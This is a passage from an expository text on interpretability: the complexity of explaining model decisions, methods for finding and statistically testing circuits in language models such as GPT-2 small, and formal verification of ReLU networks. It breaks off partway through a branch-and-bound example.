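*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tested the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks by working out how hard it is to answer the same questions about three kinds of model. The first is the perceptron, which has no hidden neurons and compares one weighted sum with a threshold. The second is the decision diagram, which checks one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer, and never checks the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams. The third is the multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward network of the earlier sections.

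| Question about one input | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs give output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

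The results in the third row vary the most. The question has the form "is there a set S such that, for all values of the other features, the output stays the same?" It involves both searching for S and checking it over many inputs, even though it concerns a single decision. The corresponding question about circuits is only NP-complete, because checking a circuit on one input takes one run.

The check is easy for a decision diagram. One discards the branches that contradict the fixed features and sees whether all the leaves that are still reachable have the same label. The only hard part left is finding a small set, which is why the problem is NP-complete.

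Both parts are easy for a perceptron. Suppose its weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, it outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 6, and all four features are 1. In the worst case, every feature outside S changes to 0. Fixing only the feature with weight 5 guarantees a sum of 5, which is too low, but fixing the features with weights 5 and 3 guarantees 8, so two features are enough. In general, if the k features with the largest contributions are not enough, no other set of k features is.

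Neither shortcut works for a multi-layer perceptron. It can compute any logical formula, so checking whether an output ever changes is as hard as checking whether a formula is always true. The results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so Barceló and colleagues needed a finer, parameterised analysis to separate shallow from deep networks. If an unproved assumption about parameterised complexity classes holds, the question in the first row is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided their weights have few digits.

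These results partly support the common belief. All four questions are at least as hard for neural networks as for perceptrons and decision diagrams, but neither of those two is easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that low complexity means a person will understand the explanation.

### One decision and all decisions

A bank may also want to know which features matter for any applicant. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output on every input, so any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output. In the loan model, this set contains all four features. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the local and global versions for the same three kinds of model. Each cell gives the local result first and the global result second.

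| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set with at most k features? | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
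| Is this feature necessary? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |

A feature is redundant if it belongs to no subset-minimal reason, and necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. A bank might want to prove that an applicant's sex is redundant. Π₂ᵖ is defined like Σ₂ᵖ, but with "for all" before "there is". It is easy to test whether a feature is necessary for a single decision, because a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output.

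For neural networks and decision diagrams, finding a small global reason is easier than finding a small local one, the opposite of the pattern for sufficient circuits. This is because a model has only one minimal global reason, while a single decision can have a huge number of minimal local reasons. For example, if a model with 20 features outputs 1 whenever at least ten of them are 1, then any ten features form a minimal reason for its output on the all-ones input, so that decision has 184,756 minimal reasons.

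To see why, suppose a model has three features, and that {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are both global reasons. Given any two inputs with the same x₂, we can build a third with x₁ from the first and x₃ from the second. The third input agrees with the first on {x₁, x₂} and with the second on {x₂, x₃}, so all three give the same output. So x₂ alone is a global reason. The same argument shows that any two global reasons can be replaced by the features they share.

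A feature belongs to the unique minimal set exactly when changing it alone can change the output on some input. An analyst can test the features separately and in any order, so a network with 100 features takes about 100 calls to a verification tool. Each call may still be slow because it has to cover all inputs.

Perceptrons are harder to explain globally. A feature with a small weight matters only if the other features can bring the sum very close to the threshold. Checking this is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. That problem is hard when the numbers have many digits.

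### When some combinations never occur

The uniqueness argument builds a new input by mixing two old ones, which works only if the mixture is itself a possible input. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) covers cases where the mixture may not be possible, and studies whether an engineer can remove a sensor or other input from a system without changing any of its decisions.

Confirming that an input can be removed is coNP-complete even when every combination of input values is possible. A simplified version of the proof takes a logical formula and adds one extra input, x₀. The system outputs 1 when x₀ is 0, and the formula's value when x₀ is 1. The engineer can remove x₀ only if the formula is true under every assignment, because x₀ changes the output under any assignment that makes the formula false. A fast general test for removable inputs would therefore also recognise formulas that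 are always true. Showing that an input is needed is easier, since it takes only one pair of combinations that differ in that input alone and give different outputs.

When some combinations of inputs cannot occur, this check also requires a search. In one of Simas's examples, a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors brakes when they read 00, steers when they read 01, and continues when they read 10 or 11. If all four readings can occur, the controller needs both sensors. If only 00 and 11 can occur, either sensor is enough, and the engineer has to choose one.

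With many inputs there can be many such choices, and each is hard to check. Simas proves that finding a sufficient set within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when a logical circuit specifies which input combinations are possible, but only coNP-complete when all combinations are possible. Finding circuits in neural networks presents the same difficulty, because two neurons that always carry the same value can replace each other, as two input features can when some combinations are impossible.

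The difference also appears in a real classifier. Simas trained a decision tree to recognise handwritten digits from images divided into sixteen blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. The tree had 121 leaves and labelled 76.7% of the held-out images correctly. The audit's goal was to find how many blocks are needed to reproduce the tree's predictions, including the incorrect ones.

| Inputs covered | Number of inputs | Blocks needed |
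|---|---|---|
| Distinct held-out images | 510 | 11 |
| All combinations of brightness levels | 4¹⁶, about 4.3 billion | 15 |

Trying every set of blocks on the held-out images gave a minimum of eleven blocks, which five different sets reached. Over all combinations, only one block is unnecessary. The second audit added four blocks to the chosen set of eleven. For each of these four, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions.

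The larger audit only had to compare pairs of the tree's leaves, not run the tree 4.3 billion times. Each leaf covers a box of brightness levels and gives one prediction. A set of blocks fails exactly when two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on every block in the set. With 121 leaves, there are at most 7,260 pairs to compare, but a neural network has no such list of leaves.

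Fifteen may not be the better answer for a user who will only supply real digits, because many of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like handwriting. But eleven is established only for those 510 images. A claim about all plausible digits would require a definition of "plausible" and another audit.

### Choosing what to give up

Nobody can expect to find the smallest exact reason for every decision of a large network. An organisation that has not yet trained its model can choose a type of model whose decisions are easier to explain. For an existing network, it can accept a reason that includes more features than necessary or one that holds only with high probability. The larger reason is safer when somebody might deliberately set the remaining features, because a reason that holds for most random values may fail for the values an attacker picks.

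Finding a subset-minimal reason takes one check per feature. The method starts with all features and goes through them in turn, dropping each one if the rest remain sufficient. For applicant 1111, starting with x₁ gives {x₂, x₃, x₄}, while starting with x₄ and working backwards gives {x₁}. The result depends on the order, but it never contains a superfluous feature, because any set of features that contains a sufficient reason is also sufficient. Circuits lack this guarantee because removing several neurons together can restore an output that removing any one of them breaks. For a neural network, each check is still a coNP-complete problem.

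Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, argue for defining reasons probabilistically because exact reasons are often too large to be useful. Altering a small patch almost anywhere in an image can change a classifier's output, so an exact reason has to cover most of the image, wherever the object is. They call a set of features δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. For applicant 1111, {x₂, x₃} is 0.75-relevant, because with those two features fixed, the model rejects only when x₁ and x₄ are both 0.

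This weaker claim does not make the exact problem easier. Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search with exact comparisons of probabilities and contains Σ₂ᵖ. The comparison is hard only when the true probability may be extremely close to δ. If the analyst can tolerate a margin γ, sampling is enough to make it. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) gives a test that draws ⌈2 ln 3/γ²⌉ random inputs and is right with probability at least 2/3. With a margin of 0.1, the test takes 220 forward passes regardless of the number of features. Repeating it makes an error less likely.

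The search remains hard even with this margin. Returning all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of d^0.99 unless P = NP.

Dropping features one at a time is also less reliable with probabilities. For applicant 0111, the model approves 9 of the 16 possible inputs when no feature is fixed, but only 1 of 8 when x₁ is fixed at 0. A larger set can therefore be less relevant than a smaller one, so dropping two features may work when dropping either one fails. For decision trees and some similar models, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that polynomial time is enough to find a locally minimal set, from which no single feature can be dropped. Finding a subset-minimal one in polynomial time requires a solver for NP problems.

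### Models that are easier to explain

Combining simple models can make them hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. Checking a reason is in P for one decision tree or one linear model but coNP-complete for an ensemble of either. Checking stays hard even when the individual models are tiny, because a tree that tests three features can represent one clause of a 3-SAT formula.

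Limiting an ensemble to a few models makes its decisions easier to explain only if the models are trees. With three trees of 100 leaves each, there are at most a million combinations of leaves to check. The problem is already hard with two linear models, because one can test whether a sum is at least some number and the other whether it is at most that number, so together they can express the subset-sum problem.

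Additive models avoid much of this difficulty. They apply a separate function to each feature, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. As with a perceptron, one can rank the features by how far changing each could move the sum towards the other decision, and keep the highest-ranked. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the hard part is computing how far each feature can move the sum.

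| Functions in the additive model | Values a feature can take | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the kinds studied | A small fixed list | P |
| Smooth piecewise polynomials | Any number in a range | P |
| Neural networks or boosted trees | Any number in a range | coNP-hard |

If the list of values is short, one can try them all. The minimum of a piecewise polynomial is easy to compute, but finding the minimum of a neural network is hard even when the network has only one input.

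A neural additive model uses one small network per feature, which confines this difficulty to networks that verification tools can handle. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use such a tool to estimate each feature's largest possible effect on the output precisely enough to rank all the features. Binary search then finds the shortest sufficient list from the top of the ranking with only a few checks of the full model. The reasons cover only changes within a set distance of the original input, which is a weaker guarantee than the definition at the start of this section requires.

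They compared the method with the one-at-a-time method on three medical and financial datasets. In this comparison, the one-at-a-time method tried the features that seemed least influential first. On two of the datasets, they also replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The table gives averages.

| Dataset | Smallest reason | One-at-a-time method | Sampling | Sampled reasons that were sufficient |
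|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s | – | – |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 2.7 features, 5 s | 31% |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s | 3.0 features, 7 s | 25% |

The new method was much faster on two datasets and somewhat slower on the third. Sampling took seconds and gave shorter explanations, but most were wrong because the samples missed feature values that pushed the sum past the threshold.

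## Checking by running the model on samples

Researchers check most circuits in language models by patching everything outside the circuit, running the model on a sample of inputs, and comparing the outputs with the full model's. This needs only forward passes, so it works on models far too large for a verification tool.

### Testing one circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna". The patched values come from a corrupted sentence in which a third name replaces the second "Tom", so neither Anna nor Tom is the obvious answer.

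The components in this work are usually edges. The input to each attention head or perceptron block in a transformer is the sum of the outputs of earlier ones, and each term in that sum is an edge. Patching an edge changes one component's output in a single sum and does not change that output where other components use it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

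A test on one pair of sentences takes three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Anna" to "Tom".
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original sentence again with the saved values on every edge outside the circuit, and record the preference again.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and keep at least 85% of the model's performance, on a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the original run scores 1. Testing one such circuit on 50 pairs takes 150 forward passes.

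### The cost of finding a circuit

The simplest way to find a circuit is to patch each edge separately and keep the edges that affect the output. For GPT-2 small with 50 pairs of sentences, this takes about 1.6 million forward passes.

It can also discard too much. In the four-neuron network from the first section, removing only neuron a or only neuron b doesn't change the output on input 111, so testing each neuron separately would discard both. The resulting circuit outputs 0.

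ACDC avoids this by leaving each unimportant edge patched while it tests the next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it measures the KL divergence, which is how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's. It counts the edge as unimportant if patching it raises the divergence by less than a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

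The threshold limits how much the divergence can increase at each step, but these increases can add up. ACDC removed more than 32,000 edges in that case, so a threshold of 0.001 would guarantee only that the final divergence is below about 32, a bound too loose to be useful. The analyst therefore has to test the finished circuit.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so it needs no more passes than testing every edge separately. The number of edges grows only with about the square of the number of nodes, so the published algorithm does not fit the description in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), which says that ACDC's computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes. According to *Information Flow Routes* (2024), ACDC takes eight minutes on one GPU with 50 examples of the names task.

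Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges together. It uses a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each activation. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The estimate for an edge is the difference between its corrupted and original values, multiplied by the gradient. Syed and colleagues applied the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP).

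The estimate fails when the gradient at the original input doesn't reflect the effect of the full change. Suppose the output is min(1, z), and the corrupted sentence changes z from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no change. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, which they call EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"). With five blends, z takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at z = 0.6 and 0 at the other values, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, closer to the true change of −1.

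The table gives the cost of each method on GPT-2 small. The last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Passes per pair of sentences | Forward passes for 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every edge separately | 32,493 forward | 1,624,650 |
| ACDC | At most 32,493 forward | At most 1,624,650 |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 200 |
| EAP-IG, five blends | 6 forward, 5 backward | 800 |

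The gap between patching and attribution patching widens on larger models. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that, in general, patching k components on n inputs takes a number of passes proportional to nk, while attribution patching takes a number proportional to n.

EAP gains this speed by giving up some accuracy. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching and overstated those effects about twofold. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful, so this result is weaker evidence for EAP than it seems. In their tests on six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

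Syed and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. If EAP leaves 1,000 edges, ACDC takes about 50,000 passes for 50 pairs instead of 1.6 million.

### Regression instead of patching

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without patching or gradients. It runs the model once on each input and saves the activations. It then uses linear regression to predict each activation from earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The nonzero coefficients become the edges of the circuit.

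The regression takes on the order of ML(L − 1)d²/(2√ε) operations for M inputs and L locations in the model with d activations each, where ε is the error at which the fitting stops. This does not depend on the length of the inputs, whereas the cost of EAP-IG's extra passes does. Yin and colleagues calculate that, for inputs much shorter than d tokens, CircuitLasso is cheaper when the number of tokens exceeds

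L(L − 1) / (24 S(2 + f)√ε),

where S is the number of transformer blocks and f is the width of each block's hidden layer divided by d. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and f = 4. With two locations per block and ε = 0.0001, the threshold is about 32 tokens. This is a rough guide, because the analysis drops constant factors. It also counts only one backward pass for EAP-IG. Counting all five blends would lower the threshold about fivefold.

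Yin and colleagues compared the methods on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on the names task. They counted each edge that a method missed or wrongly added as an error.

| Method | Mean time | Mean number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 16.3 s | 3.16 |
| EAP | 33.7 s | 3.61 |
| EAP-IG | 49.1 s | 2.98 |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate, but no method was very accurate. CircuitLasso made an average of 2.4 errors per circuit on the 16 known circuits, which have an average of only 3.3 edges each.

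The savings matter most for features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. With 32,768 features per layer, two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small have about 1.07 billion possible edges, far too many to patch one at a time. But two features can rise and fall together without either affecting the other, and Yin and colleagues warn against reading the regression coefficients as exact causal effects. A circuit found by regression therefore still needs a patching test.

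### Causal scrubbing

So far the claim has been only that certain parts are enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers usually also want to say what each part computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test for such claims. If a neuron only detects whether some feature is present, then swapping its activation for one from any other input with the same feature should do no harm. The test makes every swap that the hypothesis allows, all at once:

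1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each part that the hypothesis links to a feature, pick a random input with the same value of that feature as the reference input, and take the part's activation from there.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, pick one random input and take their activations from it.
4. If the hypothesis also says how a part computes its feature, build that part's activation by applying steps 2 and 3 to the parts that feed it.
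5. Compute the output and score it against the correct answer for the reference input.

The analyst repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average score with the original model's. A large drop means the hypothesis allowed a swap that matters.

The four-neuron network is small enough that we can work out the result exactly. Here the score is the share of cases in which the scrubbed network gives the same output as the original, with all eight inputs equally likely.

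| Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|
| a detects "x₁ and x₂ are both 1"; b and c are unimportant | 75% |
| Same for a; c detects "only x₃ is 1"; b is unimportant | 92% |
| Same for a and c; b also detects "x₁ and x₂ are both 1" | 100% |

Setting b to zero never changes this network's output, but the second score comes from resampling, which sometimes gives b the value 1 while a and c are both 0. No real input produces that combination, and it makes the output 1.

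The third hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about b, which is 0 on input 110. The error doesn't affect the score because a already makes the output 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1. A high score therefore shows that the allowed swaps have little effect on the output, but not that the description of each part is right.

Detailed hypotheses take more computation to test because every branch needs its own input. Suppose each part depends on three earlier parts, and the hypothesis goes back four levels. Each scrubbed output then combines 3⁴ = 81 inputs for the important paths and up to 40 for the unimportant parts, for a total of up to 121. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and the most detailed one required combining up to 51 inputs.

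That hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, where 0% corresponds to randomly shuffled answers. Two less detailed versions recovered 88% and 84%. A simple account of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, recovered only 35%, and a more elaborate one recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the team gave up interpretability research partly because of such results, and that he thought it infeasible to explain realistic models faithfully. Others have since used the method with more success on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

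Scrubbing can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the output contains two error terms that are always equal, each with variance 1, so their sum has variance 4. If the test draws them from different inputs, they become independent, and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model's smaller errors can hide a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether the score changes.

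### How many samples are enough

Suppose an analyst has fixed a circuit and wants to know how often it fails, meaning that its output differs from the model's by more than some tolerance. Each independently drawn input gives a pass or a fail. If the true failure rate is p and the rate in n tests is q, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|q − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For an error of at most t = 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 inputs. At three forward passes each, the test takes about 55,000 passes. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the network's size, but it quadruples when t is halved.

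If a circuit fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives p = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

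A test on 50 sentences, the number in the ACDC run described above, can rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

These formulas assume that the analyst fixed the circuit before drawing the test inputs. A search that tries many circuits on the same inputs may pick one that scores well on them by chance. The analyst can correct for this by requiring the estimate to hold for every circuit the search could have returned. GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ sets of edges, so this correction increases the number of inputs needed from 18,400 to about 113 million. If the analyst instead draws fresh inputs after the search, 18,400 are enough.

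The guarantee also covers only the distribution from which the analyst sampled, and it extends to another only if the two are not too different. If a circuit fails on at most 1 in 10,000 test inputs, and no input is more than 50 times as common in use as in the test, it fails on at most 1 in 200 inputs in use. No such limit exists when somebody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Hadad and colleagues found that even small changes to the sampled inputs can break a circuit.

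A claim about a circuit also includes the choice of patching values. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly when the patched values came from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when they were zeros. Running the model on more samples would not settle which kind of patching is appropriate.

### Known circuits as statistical hypotheses

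Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through formal statistical tests. Two came from the compiled transformers and four from trained ones. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should outscore the model about half the time. It fails if the data show that the true chance is outside the range 40–60%.
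- Independence: with the circuit removed, the model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a path that the test has added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
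| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for names and one for years, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the names circuit and about 50% from the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far above it half the time and far below it the other half passes. Passing any of the three tests is weak evidence, since it means only that the data did not reveal a problem. Smaller samples make passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem.

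A fourth test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to support, at the usual 5% significance level, the claim that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The names and years circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges, so although they are imperfect, they are clearly much better than arbitrary parts of the network.

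Removing a circuit to see whether performance drops gave stranger results. On the tasks involving names and years, replacing activations throughout the model with values from altered sentences reduced performance less than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros.

### Counterexamples to the usual measures

Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the names circuit, judged it by three measures that many researchers have since adopted. In the notation used here, F(C) is the score of circuit C, M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit without the components in K.

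- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C such that removing v from C∖K changes the score substantially.

Most circuits have too many subsets for an exact check of completeness, so researchers test a sample of them.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that the measures can mislead even when computed exactly. In one example, component A performs a task perfectly, two other components always output +1 and −1, and the model adds all three outputs. The constants cancel when both are present, but including only one of them with A makes the answer wrong.

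| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full model passes all three tests even though two of its three components do nothing useful. The circuit of A and +1 counts as incomplete, but removing a component would complete it. The results also depend on how finely the analyst divides the model. If the analyst treats the two constants as one component, removing it has no effect, so the full model no longer counts as minimal.

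In the second example, a task needs component A and either B₁ or its backup B₂, which B₁ normally suppresses. The circuit {A, B₁} is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because removing B₁ breaks the circuit but not the full model, which switches to B₂.

### Why repeated searches disagree

Backups also help explain why the same method can return different circuits on different runs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three ways edges into one component can combine. With an AND gate, the component needs all of its edges; with an OR gate, one is enough; and with an ADDER gate, each contributes a share. The circuit a search finds depends on whether it starts from the original input and patches edges, or starts from the corrupted input and restores them.

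| Gate | Patching one edge | Restoring one edge |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Almost no effect |
| OR | Almost no effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Most methods patch edges, so they find AND and ADDER gates but have trouble with OR gates. A greedy method such as ACDC removes the edges of an OR gate until one is left, and which one is left depends on the order of testing. EAP estimates each edge's effect separately and tends to miss all the edges of an OR gate.

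Patching two edges at a time would reveal many backups, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges. Chen and colleagues instead run the search twice, once patching edges and once restoring them, and compare the results. Edges found only by patching belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This roughly doubles the computation the search needs.

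A test on the names task checked the labels by removing one or two edges from the same component. For OR gates, removing one edge made little difference. For AND gates, removing one did almost as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing the second added substantially to the damage. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, some of its ADDER edges are missing from the other, and the comparison mislabels them as AND or OR.

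## Checking a claim over every input

Sampling can show that failures are rare, but it can't rule them out. The alternative is to check a claim over a whole region of inputs at once. The verification problem is to decide whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. Such an input is called a counterexample, and if there are none, the claim holds for the whole region.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. The inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds. The outputs are scores for five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One claim is that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed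 threshold. Here the region is the set of all such encounters, and a forbidden output is a score above the threshold. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, these tests would have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 500,000 encounters of the simulated kind fail.

### Why counterexamples are hard to find

Deciding whether a claim about a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so deciding whether it has none is coNP-complete. The first section showed how to turn a logical formula into a network when every input is 0 or 1. Verification regions usually also contain the numbers between 0 and 1, so a hardness proof has to exclude those.

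For a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", Katz and colleagues use the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃)).

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. If the output neuron adds up these values for all m clauses, its output is m exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula.

To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, they also required that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) be at most ε, for some small ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that an input of 1/2 also passes, because both terms are then zero. This mistake can make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses that contain all three, and no assignment satisfies all eight. But if every input is 1/2, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true.

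Sälzer and Lange's repair requires ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) to equal 1/2, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the argument that the problem is in NP. A counterexample is short evidence only if it can be written with few digits, and the original proof did not show that this is possible. They instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as the evidence. With the state of every ReLU fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether there is a counterexample that activates exactly those ReLUs, and find one if there is. The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists, which is 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. If n is bounded by a constant, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

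Checking a claim over every input is hard even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

### Few inputs and many layers

The networks in these proofs need one input for each variable of the formula, whereas ACAS Xu has only five inputs. Having few inputs makes checking easier because it limits the number of regions into which a ReLU network divides the input space. The network is linear on each region, so one can search each region quickly. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 regions if it has two inputs, but can have about 2.7 × 10²³ if it has ten.

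There is probably no cleverer method that avoids this growth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. Each further hidden layer moves the problem up one level, to W[2], W[3] and so on. The September 2026 version also derives lower bounds on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis the following month, so those bounds lost their support, but the W-hardness results do not depend on it.

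If the number of layers has no limit, the problem is NP-hard even when the network takes a single number as input. Depth can make even a function of one number complicated. Two neurons can compute 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into another such pair doubles the number of rises and falls, so 30 pairs in a row (60 neurons) produce about a billion straight pieces.

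Claims about transformers can be even harder to check. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), models with both an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which writes it, are so expressive that almost all such questions about them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. This result applies to idealised models that can run for any number of steps. If one limits the length of the input and the output, one can in principle try every text, but GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

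### Bounding and splitting

Most leading verification tools use branch and bound, which computes limits on every neuron and splits the problem into cases when these limits are too loose. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

- p = ReLU(x)
- q = ReLU(−x)
- y = p + q

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the claim is that y is always below 1.5. The claim is true because y is the absolute value of x, but a tool has to prove it from the weights.

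Interval bounds are the simplest way to start. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so p and q each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this bound doesn't prove the claim. The bound is loose because it allows p and q to be 1 at the same time, which no input can cause.

The tool then picks a neuron that might be active or inactive, here p, and treats the two cases separately.

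| Case | x | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| p active | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
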